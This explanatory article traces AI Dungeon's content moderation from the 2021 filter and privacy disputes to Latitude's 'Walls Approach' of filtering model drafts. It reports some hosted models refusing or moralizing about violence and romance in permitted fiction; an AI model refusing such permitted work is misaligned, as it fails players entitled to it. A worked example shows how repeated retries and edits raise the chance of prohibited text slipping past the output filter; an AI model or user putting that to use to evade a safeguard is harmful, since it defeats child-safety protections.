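# AI Dungeon's Revised Content Policy for Private and Published Stories

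## Why Latitude changed its rules

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model, a program that predicts which words are likely to come next, continues whatever story the player types. Nick Walton, then a student at Brigham Young University, built the first version at a hackathon in spring 2019. He put a much better version online that December and founded the company Latitude with his brother Alan to run it. The game had 100,000 players within a week and more than a million by February 2020, according to *2019*, an essay on the game's history from 50 Years of Text Games.

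In April 2021 Latitude began checking players' stories for sexual content involving minors. Staff read some of the private stories that the software flagged, and the company banned some players, a number of them by mistake. Latitude later adopted a different content policy, which people usually date to 2022. Under it, Latitude does not penalise players for private single-player stories, which only they can open. The company has rules for published stories and restricts a narrow range of things the model may write. Latitude calls its reliance on model limits instead of penalties in private play the "Walls Approach".

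### How a turn works

A story in AI Dungeon starts from a short opening text. One stock opening introduces Ragnar, a wizard who has come to a ruin in search of a magical book. In a play-through printed in 50 Years of Text Games, the model added that fire or some other heat had destroyed the book. The player typed "search for another book", and the model continued with the discovery of a small old volume the next day. On every turn, the player types an action or a piece of narration, the game sends it to the model with the recent text of the story, and the model returns a few more sentences.

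The model works only from the text it receives, with no separate map or inventory. At one stage, that text was the last eight exchanges plus any facts the player had pinned. Players can edit or undo the model's output, or ask for another attempt. In the Ragnar story, the model first made the wizard weak and tired. The player asked for a new version and got one in which the wizard felt stronger than ever.

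The player and the model therefore both write the finished story, and it is hard to tell from the text who wrote which parts. Utah Business, a regional magazine that covered the 2021 dispute, described the model as the player's "co-author" and reported that most of the pornographic detail in the game came from the model, even where a player had prompted it. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reported that some players complained of unprompted sexual scenes after they had only tried to mount a dragon to travel.

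This causes a problem for moderation, which Latitude uses to mean action against a player or their content, such as a flag, a ban or a staff review. A forbidden passage in a story is weak evidence that the player wanted it. Because the game sends earlier text back to the model on each turn, a filter that checks the whole request also checks sentences the model wrote.

Within days of the game's December 2019 launch, Walton acknowledged on its Reddit forum that the model could produce unwelcome material, and Latitude added an optional "safe mode" that blocked suggestions containing certain words. In the game's first months, players posted examples of the model writing children into sexual scenes. In the summer of 2020, Latitude gave paying subscribers a stronger model called Dragon, which ran on GPT-3, a commercial model from OpenAI. OpenAI required most of its customers to use its filters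 for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but Wired reported that it made an exception for Latitude. As late as February 2021, Walton told Utah Business that the company preferred to give players ways to avoid content rather than restrict it.

### The filter of April 2021

On 26 April 2021, without telling players beforehand, Latitude switched on a test system meant to stop the model from generating sexual content involving minors. Some players began to get the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" in the middle of their stories and spent the day guessing why. Latitude published a statement on 27 April that defined the target as sexual or suggestive content involving minors, including fantasy material about characters who appear to be minors. The company promised to keep supporting consensual adult content, violence and profanity.

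The filter also blocked or flagged a good deal of permitted text. The best known of these false positives was the phrase "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* described two more, both from one player. The filter flagged a story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player used a swear word, and in another story, where the player was a mother, it blocked ordinary scenes such as hugging the children goodbye before work. Walton told Vice that these flags were errors. Players also posted screenshots of false negatives, prohibited text that the filter had failed to catch.

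Neither Latitude nor the press gave an error rate, so these examples show what kinds of mistakes the filter made but not how often. Still, in its later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude called the filter "rushed" and "poorly executed", and conceded that the many false positives made it hard even for players who understood the rule to write stories.

The other complaint was about privacy. Latitude said in its statement that it reviewed flagged content to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law. Vice reported that the company added on the chat service Discord that a reviewer would stop reading if a flag looked wrong, but if it looked right, might go on to read the player's other stories for signs of prohibited use. So a single flag from software that was often wrong could expose all of a player's private stories to an employee. Walton answered that staff looked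 only at the "very few cases" that broke the terms of service, but somebody had to read a story to find out whether it did.

A security flaw made matters worse that same week. A player found a way to read every story in the game, downloaded several hundred thousand adventures from four days in April, and found words suggesting explicit sex in 31 percent of a sample of 188,000. A word count is a crude measure, and Latitude soon fixed the flaw, but players now had reason to think that a large share of the stories open to review contained sexual material that their authors had never meant to show anyone. One player who spoke to Vice had been using the game to work through experiences of child sexual assault, a use for which keyword filters and reviewers are both unwelcome.

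Latitude's staff had already been banning players who they learned had generated sexual content about children. In 2021, software began issuing some of the bans, and the company admitted that the first version of the filter had banned people who had done nothing wrong.

### Who raised the alarm

Accounts differ on what led to the rule change. In Wired's report of 7 May 2021, OpenAI says it found the content in April with its own new monitoring system and asked Latitude to take immediate action. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the magazine that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one". Utah Business also reports that OpenAI brought its concerns to Latitude.

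Latitude says that it approached OpenAI first, after learning in early 2021 that players were publishing stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children. By its account, OpenAI then changed its content policy, with Latitude's agreement, and had Latitude choose between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which also blocked sex and fantasy violence. Latitude feared that OpenAI would otherwise shut the game down.

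Both companies had a reputation to protect, and Latitude wrote its version well after the event. Both accounts could be partly true, since each company may have noticed different material at different times. But they point to different problems. Anyone can read published stories, and a company can deal with them by moderating what players publish. A monitoring system at the model's supplier can also pick up text from private play. The filter that Latitude switched on in April covered private stories too, which is easier to explain if the pressure came from OpenAI's monitoring. Latitude does attribute the manual reviews to OpenAI's requirements.

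### Bans for words the player had not written

Players searched for the source of the prohibited text and found some of it in Latitude's own training data. Latitude had fine-tuned its models, or trained existing models further on a smaller set of texts, so that their output would read like an adventure game. For the December 2019 version, Walton had used stories scraped from ChooseYourStory, a website for amateur interactive fiction. Latitude said it fine-tuned Dragon on "AI Dungeon data". The company has since confirmed that community members found unsafe material in the fine-tuning set, though it did not identify the texts. It removed the material and trained a new model.

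This did not solve the problem. Latitude wrote that, after further review, it found unsafe data in OpenAI's base model too, the general model underneath the fine-tuning. The model kept generating prohibited passages, and the company sometimes banned players for content they had not written. Latitude gave no evidence for its claim about the base model, and none of these accounts includes OpenAI's response. The claim is still plausible, because GPT-3 had learned from an enormous amount of text from the web.

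This is probably the most important of Latitude's admissions for the later policy. Banning a player implies that the player is responsible for the text, but Latitude had supplied some of the bad examples itself, sold access to a model that reproduced them, and then punished customers for the result. An anonymous commenter on the technology site Techdirt complained of something similar, saying that players were automatically banned for submitting the model's own output back to it. This is a single unverified comment, but it is consistent with how a turn works.

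### The leak

On 27 May 2021, a month after the filter went live, Latitude learned that somebody had posted around 100 excerpts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. According to Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident*, the company traced the excerpts to Taskup, a firm it had never hired, and asked OpenAI about it. OpenAI investigated and reported that the vendor it used to label training text had been using Taskup, and that a single Taskup contractor was responsible. The contractor was labelling text to help OpenAI identify sexual content involving children. The samples included AI Dungeon stories, which Latitude said had gone to the vendor without Latitude's knowledge or permission.

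The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify one player. Latitude thought the player might have typed real names and places into a story. Nobody published the information, but the episode supported a fear players had voiced in April, that their private stories would be shared more widely than they had been told.

The leak did not come from Latitude's own reviewers, and the company denies ever having used contractors for moderation. It accepts blame for telling players about the leak late. Its lawyers had advised it to report the leak to all the authorities responsible under the GDPR, the European data protection law, before telling them. OpenAI also insisted at the time on approving all communications, which took longer than Latitude would have liked.

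### August 2021

Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes Latitude's mid-August announcement of a new arrangement with OpenAI. Until then, a player whose input triggered OpenAI's filter could not continue. Under the new arrangement, the game would send such a request to one of Latitude's own models so that the story could go on, though these models took longer to respond. The announcement also implies that OpenAI's filter was running on the game by the summer, whatever choice Latitude had been given in the spring. An OpenAI spokesperson had already told Wired in May that Latitude must now use the filter.

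With this change, a triggered filter determined which model would answer and no longer had to stop the game. OpenAI could keep text it objected to away from its own model, and Latitude could apply its own narrower rules to the rest. Techdirt expected the change to reduce false flags and suspensions, so the announcement should not be treated as the end of all penalties.

Latitude stopped the manual reviews that month. It later wrote that players had made it "loud and clear" that the reviews invaded their privacy, and that it agreed. Latitude also maintains that OpenAI had required the reviews, so the new arrangement with OpenAI may well have allowed it to stop, though the company does not say so.

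### The change of supplier

Rerouting requests was a stopgap, and Latitude later replaced OpenAI as its main supplier. One replacement was GPT-J, a model from the research group EleutherAI with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). GPT-J was free for anyone to run. A participant in the online discussion *New GPT-3 competitor* remarked that people locked out of OpenAI's service were using it heavily for that reason. In an undated roadmap, Latitude said it had already shipped a fine-tuned GPT-J as the new version of Griffin, its standard model, and that a new Dragon was still to come.

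The other replacement came from AI21 Labs, a company that sells access to its own language models. AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022), a customer story published on 20 December to promote AI21's products, gives two reasons for the switch. The first was that OpenAI's "policy of non-violence" got in the way of quests, swords and fights, and Ryan Seamons, Latitude's vice president of product, wanted a partner "who understands the nuances of the creative use case". The second was cost. Latitude began with Jurassic-1 Jumbo, which has 178 billion parameters, and then moved to Jurassic-1 Grande, which has 17 billion and was cheaper and faster.

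The point about cost is plausible because Seamons called AI one of the company's largest running expenses. The restriction on violence, however, can only have become a serious obstacle after the 2021 dispute, because AI Dungeon had run on GPT-3 from the summer of 2020 with Latitude exempt from OpenAI's usual filters. AI21 doesn't mention that dispute, the bans or the leak. Latitude puts more weight on privacy and independence in its own accounts. It now demands stricter data protection from its suppliers and has set up its systems so that no single supplier can disrupt the game. None of these sources gives OpenAI's reasons for its part in the split.

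Latitude also did not split from OpenAI completely. It says OpenAI is no longer its "primary" provider, and in June 2023 its *Product Updates* listed ChatGPT, an OpenAI product, among the options for its top subscribers.

### When the policy began

Latitude announced the new approach in a post titled "Our Shift to the Walls Approach". The company's help pages refer to the post without giving its date. *OpenAI and Filters* says the company published it "last year", but that page is undated. Its footer has the year 2023, but the footers are unreliable, since the page on the Taskup leak has 2024 in its footer and describes August 2022 as recent.

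*OpenAI and Filters* could date from 2022 or 2023. It belongs to the AI Dungeon Guidebook, a help site that Latitude launched in August 2022. It closes with the same paragraph as the Taskup page, so Latitude may have written the two together, not long after the launch. In that case, "last year" means 2021. But the page also describes the collection of model data as anonymous and opt-in, and Latitude introduced such a setting on 29 November 2022. If the page refers to that setting, it dates from the last weeks of 2022 at the earliest and could easily be from 2023, which would put the post in 2022.

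The post most likely appeared between August 2021 and the end of 2022. Latitude ended manual moderation in August 2021, so at least one part of the "2022" policy, the promise that staff would not review private stories, dates from the year of the dispute.

The rules for published stories are harder to date. Latitude had disabled Explore, the feature for finding other players' work, by the time Utah Business wrote about the game in May 2021, and it announced the feature's return in the undated roadmap. On 18 November 2022, Latitude recorded a fix to the message players see when a moderator blocks their content. So moderators were blocking content and giving reasons by then, but when they started is unknown.

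## What the policy allows in private and in public

Latitude's promise about private stories dates from 2021, and the usual date of 2022 applies only to the rules for published ones. According to its update log, Latitude let all players publish their work again on 24 September 2021 and announced the Walls Approach on 30 September. It began enforcing updated guidelines for published content on 5 July 2022. Latitude has rewritten its help pages several times since then, so a rule that appears on them in 2026 may not have existed in 2022.

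### Three levels of visibility

Players can make a story private, unlisted or published, according to Latitude's help page *What is Private, Unlisted, and Published Content?* as of March 2026. Private is the default. Latitude's *Community Guidelines*, as of April 2026, set the rules and penalties for each level.

| Visibility | Who can open the story | Rules | Possible penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
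| Private | Only the player who made it | Model-side limit only | None |
| Unlisted | Anyone with the link, but it does not appear in search | Model-side limit only, if the story is for "personal use" | None for personal use; otherwise unclear |
| Published | Anyone | Community Guidelines and model-side limit | Re-rating, blocking, loss of publishing rights, platform ban |

The model-side limit is the restriction on what the model may write.

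A scenario, the reusable starting point for a story, stays a private draft until its author publishes it. The author can draft changes to a published scenario, and other players keep seeing the old version until the author publishes the changes.

### The promise for private play

In *How does content moderation work?*, as it stood in March 2026, Latitude promises no "flags, suspensions, or bans for anything users do" in "unpublished, single-player content". If the model runs into its limit, the player faces no consequences, and "humans never review cases where this happens".

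Latitude had made much the same promise by 2022. *OpenAI and Filters*, written the year after the announcement, states that "no human moderates unpublished content".

This was a large change from the year before. On 28 May 2021, Latitude began automatically suspending the 5 percent of users who most often broke its content policies. The first suspension lasted 24 hours and later ones seven days, and moderators reviewed each suspension for mistakes. Once Latitude stopped suspending people for private play, it no longer had to read their stories to check for these mistakes.

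### Where the promise stops

The promise of no penalties doesn't cover multiplayer games, even unpublished ones. The host gets an eight-digit code to share, and anyone with it can join. On 1 September 2023, Latitude relabeled these games from "Private" to "Multiplayer", which made the difference clearer.

The rules for multiplayer games are less clear. Latitude subjects "interactions with other users" to its Community Guidelines, so a player who threatens another player is presumably breaking them. But the 2026 guidelines apply to what people post publicly, and friends who share a code among themselves have not posted anything. Latitude also says that its team does not read unpublished content, with no exception for multiplayer.

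The rules for unlisted stories have changed. Latitude introduced the unlisted setting on 26 May 2022 as an option for published content that kept a story off the author's profile and out of search. The guidelines covered published content, so they probably covered unlisted stories too. In 2023, Latitude's *What’s the difference between Published, Unlisted, and Private Visibility?* still defined only the private and published levels. By April 2026, the guidelines exempted unlisted stories "made for personal use". Latitude does not define personal use. Sending a link to one friend seems safe, but an author who posts the link on a large forum would find it hard to call that personal use.

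Players can also give Latitude permission to read their text. As of June 2026, Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* lists two cases. A player may let staff look at a story to get support, or may include the current prompt when sending feedback through a setting called "Improve the AI".

When a player turns on "Improve the AI", the feature logs the model's inputs and outputs, but not the player's identity. It replaced "Train the AI" in November 2022. That earlier feature had been on by default when it appeared in April 2021. In March 2023, Latitude clarified that it might share the logged text with current or potential AI suppliers.

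Latitude also planned to publish some of this material for researchers, according to its *Dataset Publication FAQ* (2023). Players would have to agree to that separately. The company would remove addresses, phone numbers and unsafe content, including sexual material, but leave in any names that appeared in the story. A player who changed their mind could stop further collection but could not withdraw sessions already collected. "Anonymous" here means that Latitude leaves out the account's identity, which does little to protect a player who has typed real names into a story.

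According to Latitude's *Understanding AI Dungeon System Settings* (2024), a player who thinks the filter for sexual content involving minors has made a mistake can press a button and carry on. The button also sends the story "anonymously" for review so that Latitude can improve the filter. A player in the middle of a story has an obvious reason to press it. Latitude does not say whether a person or a program reviews the story. If a person does, this is another exception to the promise that humans never review such cases.

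The promise ends when a player publishes a story. Private stories do not have to follow the Community Guidelines, but a player who publishes one agrees to them. Other players can then read the transcript, including the parts the model wrote. The player is responsible for those parts too. This is easier to defend than the bans of 2021, because the player could read and edit the text before choosing to show it to others.

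### What the encryption protects

Latitude encrypts saved stories so that nobody can read them without a key. When a player opens a story, Latitude decrypts it and sends it to the player's device. On each turn, Latitude also sends decrypted parts of the story to the model, which cannot work with encrypted text.

This protects players against someone who copies the saved stories but does not have the key, but it does not hide the text from the model's supplier. Since releasing Phoenix, a rebuilt version of the game, in 2023, Latitude has also sent the model's output to Hive, an outside company that scores it for safety. According to Latitude's *Managing content safety in AI Dungeon*, Hive deletes the text immediately and nobody there looks at it.

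Latitude says of private stories that "even Latitude staff cannot see them", which is too strong if taken literally. Latitude's own systems decrypt the stories, so someone with enough control over those systems could read them. In August 2022, the company said it would consider adding a layer of encryption with a key kept on the player's device, and warned that players who chose it would lose access to their stories if they reset their password. Other players could reset a password and keep their stories, so Latitude must have had some way to decrypt them. Its 2026 statement that the team "does not read or otherwise modify" unpublished content is more accurate, because it describes what staff do.

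### The August 2022 server access

That warning came after a breach on 15 August 2022, when several people got into the S3 buckets, or storage space, that Latitude rents from Amazon and changed the images on the game's landing page. They used a key that they had found through an unsecured connection Latitude had set up. Players reported the breach on Discord before the team noticed it, and the team fixed the flaw within 30 minutes of noticing. Latitude gives its account in *Unauthorized Access of S3 Buckets on August 15, 2022*.

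Latitude then discovered that the intruders had also opened a backup file of old requests to the model. Each record contained the text sent to the model, the model's reply and an anonymous user number, but no usernames, email addresses or passwords. The evidence pointed to a 54-minute stretch of requests to Davinci, an OpenAI model, from the evening of 13 December 2021, UTC. The intruders cooperated and said they had deleted the data. The 54-minute figure comes from the intruders' account and Latitude's logs, which matched.

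The requests were made more than two months after Latitude announced the Walls Approach. Nothing suggests that Latitude used the file to moderate anyone, so the breach is not evidence that it broke its promise of no human review. But the company had kept readable text from players' stories for eight months. Encrypting the saved stories could not protect this text, because the file was a separate copy of what Latitude had sent to the model.

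Players mainly objected to Latitude storing the requests at all. The company deleted its backup logs, stopped keeping requests unless players opted in, and said it would email everyone whose data the intruders might have seen. Deleting the logs probably protected privacy more than another layer of encryption would have, since the model can only process readable text anyway. Latitude also handled the disclosure better than the 2021 leak. It told players immediately, and Nick Walton answered their questions on Discord.

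### Ratings for published content

Published scenarios and stories carry one of four ratings. Latitude compares Everyone to the film rating PG, Teen to PG-13 and Mature to R. Defeating a dragon is acceptable for Everyone. Latitude gives *The Lord of the Rings* as an example of Teen and *All Quiet on the Western Front* as an example of Mature. Unrated is for adults and covers explicit sex between consenting adults, extreme gore, and anything that nobody has rated yet.

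A single detail can determine the rating. Any mention of a succubus makes a scenario at least Mature, because Latitude considers succubi "sexual beings by nature". Any use of "NSFW" ("not safe for work") makes it Unrated. If a scenario offers several openings, the whole scenario gets the highest rating among them.

The ratings help people choose what to see when they browse, and the search filter is set to Teen by default. The ratings do not restrict play, so a player can turn a scenario rated Everyone into a private horror story. Separate settings control how much violent or sexual material the model writes.

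Before an author can publish a scenario, an AI tool rates it. The author must run the tool again to publish any later changes. An author who disagrees with the result can ask on Discord for a person to review it. Unlike in 2021, the author requests the human review, and it covers text they want other people to read.

Latitude is inconsistent about how binding the tool's rating is. Its help pages say the tool assigns the rating, while the guidelines call the result a suggestion and make the author responsible for choosing a suitable rating. Most likely, authors must run the tool but may choose a different rating, which a moderator could then change and lock.

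### What players may not publish

Latitude also has a list of "unpublishable" content, which no rating makes acceptable. In the April 2026 version, it includes:

- spam, plagiarism and external links that Latitude has not approved
- professional advice, such as medical or legal advice
- hateful content, threats and the sexualisation of real people
- the glorification of self-harm or of real-world violence and tragedies
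- sexual content involving minors, incest, animals, corpses or a lack of consent

Some of the sexual rules are specific. A romance with a centaur is allowed, because a centaur has human intelligence and only a partly animal body, but one with a horse is not. Vampires are acceptable partners, but zombies are not. Sex under the influence of hypnosis or a magic potion counts as non-consensual. A note that "All characters are 18+" does not make sexual content acceptable in a story set in a high school. Fantasy prejudice, such as dwarves who hate elves, is exempt from the rule on hateful content. The guidelines leave grey areas to the moderators.

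Moderators can delete a comment, remove a cover image, change a rating, or block a scenario or story. They can also stop a player from publishing, temporarily or permanently, with or without notice. Players can appeal against a publishing restriction, but those who try to get round one, or whose violations are especially serious or frequent, may face a "total platform ban". A ban over published content would presumably cut them off from their private stories too, even though nothing they write in private single-player play can get them banned.

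### What changed after 2022

The best evidence for the 2022 rules is an earlier version of Latitude's *Community Guidelines*. It has a 2023 copyright, but its text is probably from the summer of 2022, because it describes AI Dungeon as "now a part of Voyage", Latitude's wider games platform, and gives the ten-digit number of the US suicide hotline, which adopted the short number 988 in July 2022.

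Under those rules, authors had a single NSFW tag for sexual content and graphic violence. Latitude already barred spam, hateful content, the promotion of self-harm, professional advice, and sexual content involving minors, animals, corpses or violence, but did not list incest or the glorification of real tragedies. It also barred all NSFW images. The heaviest penalty listed was permanent loss of the right to publish, and the rules did not mention a platform ban.

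The four ratings came with Phoenix, which opened for public testing in May 2023, but the changeover was gradual. Latitude's *How do I mark content as NSFW?*, which has a 2024 copyright date, still told authors to use the old tag. The automatic rating check probably came later too, since the 2023 version of Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* contains the same promise about private play but does not mention a check.

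In November 2025, Latitude mostly moved material between the Mature and Unrated ratings. Intense body horror and heavily sexualised uniforms became Unrated, while milder body horror became Mature. Latitude also banned sexual scenarios from using cover images of characters who look underage. By November 2026, Latitude's *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines* had added an automatic rating system for cover images, which also checks any words in the picture. A shirtless man can raise an image's rating no higher than Teen, and a gun that someone is just holding does not raise it at all.

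Voyage now has its own guidelines for the worlds that players publish there and the "mods" linked to them. As of August 2026, Latitude's *Voyage Community Guidelines* keep the exemption for private and unlisted work made for personal use, but they are stricter than AI Dungeon's policy about what players may publish. Voyage has no Unrated category, and players may not publish explicit sexual content. Its ratings also depend on a world's overall tone, so a single detail matters less than in AI Dungeon.

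### One scenario at each level

Suppose that a few weeks after a real mass shooting, a player writes a scenario that presents the gunman as a hero.

If the scenario stays private, the player faces no penalty. Latitude's overall prohibition, set out in *What content is not allowed on AI Dungeon?* (2024), is on content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children, and this scenario contains none. The model might avoid the violence if the player has chosen the "Safe" setting, but that doesn't affect the player's account.

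The 2026 exemption for personal use probably still applies if the player makes the scenario unlisted and sends the link to a friend, but it becomes doubtful if the player posts the link where thousands of people will see it.

The 2026 guidelines forbid the player from publishing this scenario, even with an Unrated label or a disclaimer, because it glorifies a real tragedy. If the player tries anyway, moderators can block the scenario and stop the player from publishing anything else. If the player keeps trying, moderators can ban them.

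Authors can write about the shooting, but the rule prohibits glorifying it. A scenario about a paramedic at the same scene could probably be published with a Mature rating, which covers murder and mass deaths. Latitude asks only for "discretion" with recent events.

The outcome in 2022 is harder to predict. The guidelines then had no rule about real tragedies, so the player might have been able to publish the original scenario, with an NSFW tag if it was graphic. Moderators could still have objected that it promoted violence against others, or treated it as hateful content if the gunman had chosen his victims for their race or religion. Latitude added the rule later, probably before November 2025, since its list of that month's changes does not include it.

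## What the model itself may not write

In private stories, Latitude withholds certain of the model's replies instead of penalising players.

### How the Walls Approach works

Latitude described the process in 2023, and Latitude was still using the same wording in March 2026:

1. The player takes a turn.
2. The model drafts several possible replies.
3. A filter checks the drafts.
4. If a draft passes, the game can show it to the player.
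5. If no draft passes, the game shows a message that explains what happened and offers ways to continue.

In 2021, a false positive such as "8-year-old laptop" could lead to a staff review or even a ban. Under the Walls Approach, the filter might still block a draft that mentions the laptop's age, but the game can show one that doesn't, and the player may never notice. If the filter blocks every draft, the player has to find another way to continue but keeps the account.

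Generating several replies can also improve the writing. In December 2022, AI21 Labs described a "Hydra" mode that generated several responses and picked the best one. Latitude used it to get results close to those of larger models at a lower price. The game may therefore have already had spare drafts, although neither company says that the filter used them.

It is less clear what text the filter checks. In 2026, Latitude said that players may trigger it "depending on their input". This could mean that some inputs lead the model to write prohibited replies, or that the filter also reads what the player typed. If it also reads the input, extra drafts are much less useful, because they all follow the same input.

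The message players see when the filter blocks them is also ambiguous. As of April 2026, Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* says the message tells players that their "story content is not supported". Latitude admits that the filter makes mistakes and offers the button that lets players carry on and sends the story for review. It does not explain whether the button reveals the blocked reply or only requests a new one. If the button reveals the reply, players can get past the filter even when it was right to block them.

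### The prohibited category

Latitude usually describes the prohibited category as content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. On its safety settings help page, it calls the filter the "SCIM filter", short for "Sexual Content Involving Minors". But its descriptions of what the filter covers do not all match.

| Latitude's help page | Date of copy | What the filter covers |
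|---|---|---|
| Latitude on moderation | 2023 | Content promoting or glorifying the sexual exploitation of children |
| Latitude on visibility | 2023 | Anything that "may go against our Community Guidelines" |
| Latitude on prohibited content | 2024 | Content promoting or glorifying the sexual exploitation of children |
| Latitude on visibility | March 2026 | "Extremist content" |
| Latitude on community rules | April 2026 | Content "suggesting, promoting, or glorifying" the sexual exploitation of children |
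| Latitude on safety settings | April 2026 | Sexual content involving minors |

A filter that enforced all the Community Guidelines would be far broader than the others. Under the 2026 guidelines, it would block a private romance with a zombie or a seduction by love potion, and could stop a character from giving medical advice. Players would face no penalties for private stories, but the model would have to write them under almost the same rules as published ones.

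The limit may have been broader in 2023. That year's version of Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* warned that even on the least restrictive setting the AI "may still decline to generate content against our policies". The warning was gone by April 2026. Latitude may have narrowed the filter, or just tidied up the page.

"Extremist content" is harder to interpret because Latitude does not define "extremist". The term usually refers to political or religious violence, so a filter for it might stop the model from continuing a private story that presents a mass shooter as a hero. But Latitude may have used "extremist" loosely to mean "extreme".

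The narrow description is probably the accurate one. Latitude has used it since 2023, including on its most detailed page on moderation, and the only filter message it explains is the one about minors. By August 2026, Latitude was also using the April 2026 wording for private and unlisted worlds on Voyage.

Even the narrow versions differ in ways that could matter to players. A story can depict the abuse of a child as a terrible crime without promoting or glorifying it. A filter for all sexual content involving minors might block that story anyway, and the word "suggesting" could cover even more. The player who told Vice about using the game to work through childhood sexual assault would need to know which rule applies. Latitude also doesn't explain how the filter identifies a fictional character's age, such as that of a 200-year-old elf who looks young. A player whose story is blocked therefore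 can't always tell whether the rule covers it or the filter made a mistake.

### An example with invented numbers

Latitude says players "rarely" have trouble with its filters, but it has not published error rates or the number of drafts. The numbers below are invented to show how the method works.

Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 5 percent of permitted drafts. With one permitted draft per turn, it would block the model's only draft in one turn in 20. If the model writes three permitted drafts and the filter's mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake on one draft doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely, the chance that it blocks all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, which is 0.0125 percent, or one turn in 8,000.

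Now suppose that all three drafts are prohibited and the filter misses 5 percent of prohibited drafts. The chance that it catches all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, so at least one gets through about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a single draft. Extra drafts therefore protect players against false positives but make it more likely that prohibited text gets past the filter.

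The filter's mistakes are not independent, because the same model writes every draft from the same story. If the story is about an eight-year-old laptop, all three drafts may mention it and set off the filter. As of June 2026, Latitude's *AI Models and their Differences* says that with most models the first few retries will resemble each other, because the game generates them all at once. It suggests resetting the retries or changing a word in the story to get a fresh reply.

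If the filter gets half of the drafts wrong in a tenth of stories and makes no mistakes in the rest, its average error rate is still 5 percent.

| How the mistakes occur | All three permitted drafts blocked | At least one of three prohibited drafts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| Only in a tenth of stories | 1.25% | 8.75% |
| The same for all three drafts | 5% | 5% |

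As the drafts become more alike, the extra ones help less against false positives, but they also give prohibited text fewer extra chances to get through. In the middle case, false blocks are a hundred times as common as they would be if the mistakes were independent, and they all fall on the same stories. A player with one of those stories would be stuck on about one turn in eight, while most players would never see a false block. So Latitude could be right that problems are rare, even if a few players find the game almost unusable.

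Players who want prohibited text can keep trying. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one prohibited draft gets through rises from 14 percent in one round to about 79 percent after ten. Repeated attempts are less likely to succeed when the drafts are similar, but players can edit the story and try again. Bans might deter them, while under the Walls Approach they have no reason to stop. But the filter's mistakes don't reduce other players' privacy, and any prohibited text that gets through stays private unless the player shares it.

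### The optional safety settings

The filter for sexual content involving minors applies whatever settings a player chooses. The AI Safety Settings, which came with the Phoenix release in 2023, let players add further limits. They replaced "Safe Mode" because players had complained that the model still produced uncomfortable scenes with that mode on.

There are three levels, which Latitude compares roughly to film ratings:

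- **Safe** (PG) is the default. It is supposed to prevent sexual, hateful, violent or "triggering" content.
- **Moderate** (PG-13) reduces this content.
- **Mature** (R) does not limit it. Players must confirm that they are at least 18.

The setting applies to the player's whole account, so someone who plays a Mature scenario on Safe should get a tamer version of it.

Latitude applies the setting using Hive's safety score for each reply. If the score does not meet the player's chosen threshold, the game offers a different reply or tells the player there was a problem. This is much like the Walls Approach, except that the player can choose and change the limit. Latitude does not say whether Hive's scores also help run the filter for sexual content involving minors.

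Hive also receives scenario images and some scenario content. In 2023, Latitude said it would also send Hive all published scenarios and adventures for scoring, to keep wrongly tagged material out of search results. Latitude says Hive does not train models on any of the data.

Latitude says it sends the model's output to Hive, but doesn't say whether it also sends what the player types. Even if it sends only the output, Hive often receives names and details the player typed, because the model repeats them. Latitude mentions no exception for players who use the Mature setting, so Hive probably scores their stories too.

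### Rules from the companies that supply the models

A company that supplies a model can have its own usage rules and filters. Latitude chose AI21 Labs partly because OpenAI had restricted violence, but AI21 had rules too. Its *Responsible use*, in a copy from August 2024, prohibited customers from using its models for child pornography, hate speech, the promotion of self-harm or the "glorification of violent events". An app with more than 100 monthly users had to let them report harmful text, and AI21 could suspend customers who broke the rules.

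The rules may have been different when Latitude first signed up. As they stood in 2024, they would have allowed sword fights but probably not a story that glorifies a mass shooting, even if the story was private. The requirement to offer a reporting button was easier to reconcile with Latitude's promise of privacy, because it relied on players to report text themselves.

OpenAI's models were back in AI Dungeon by June 2023, this time through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Latitude's *About our Premium AI Models* says the company chose Azure mainly for its reputation for privacy and security, and that Azure never passes players' data to OpenAI, which mattered to players after the 2021 leak.

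But Azure had content filters too, and players were triggering them unexpectedly. On 19 June 2023, Latitude said it had gained more control over these filters and would experiment with adjusting them. ChatGPT also worked only on the Safe and Moderate settings. In October 2023, Latitude made ChatGPT the default model for new subscribers, replacing AI21's Dragon, and fixed bugs that had let some players use it on the Mature setting. New subscribers who kept the default therefore had a much stricter limit than Latitude's policy required.

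ChatGPT could also be prudish without any filter. Latitude complained of its "moralizing tendencies" about violence and romance, and *Improvements to AI Dungeon Help It Master the Art of Storytelling* called it "puritanical". Latitude and the reviewer both preferred Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI that Latitude had begun testing in December 2023. Latitude still added another OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, as an experiment on 20 February 2024, according to its *AI Models and Change Log*. Only subscribers to the Legend and Mythic plans could use it, as Latitude's *AI Versions and Updates* explains.

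By April 2025, Latitude's *What are the different AI models in AI Dungeon?* no longer listed any text models under OpenAI's name. The June 2026 list included DeepSeek and GLM models from China, Google's Gemma, and versions of Mistral's models and Meta's Llama that Latitude or others had trained further. The developers of these models let other companies download and run them, so Latitude depends less on any one supplier than it did in 2021.

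Some of these models still refuse to continue a story, writing something like "I'm sorry, but I can't continue" in the story itself, whereas Latitude's filter displays a separate message. Latitude calls the models' refusals a "model hallucination" caused by "censored training data". "Hallucination" normally means that a model has made something up, so it is a strange word for refusals, which developers often train models to give on purpose.

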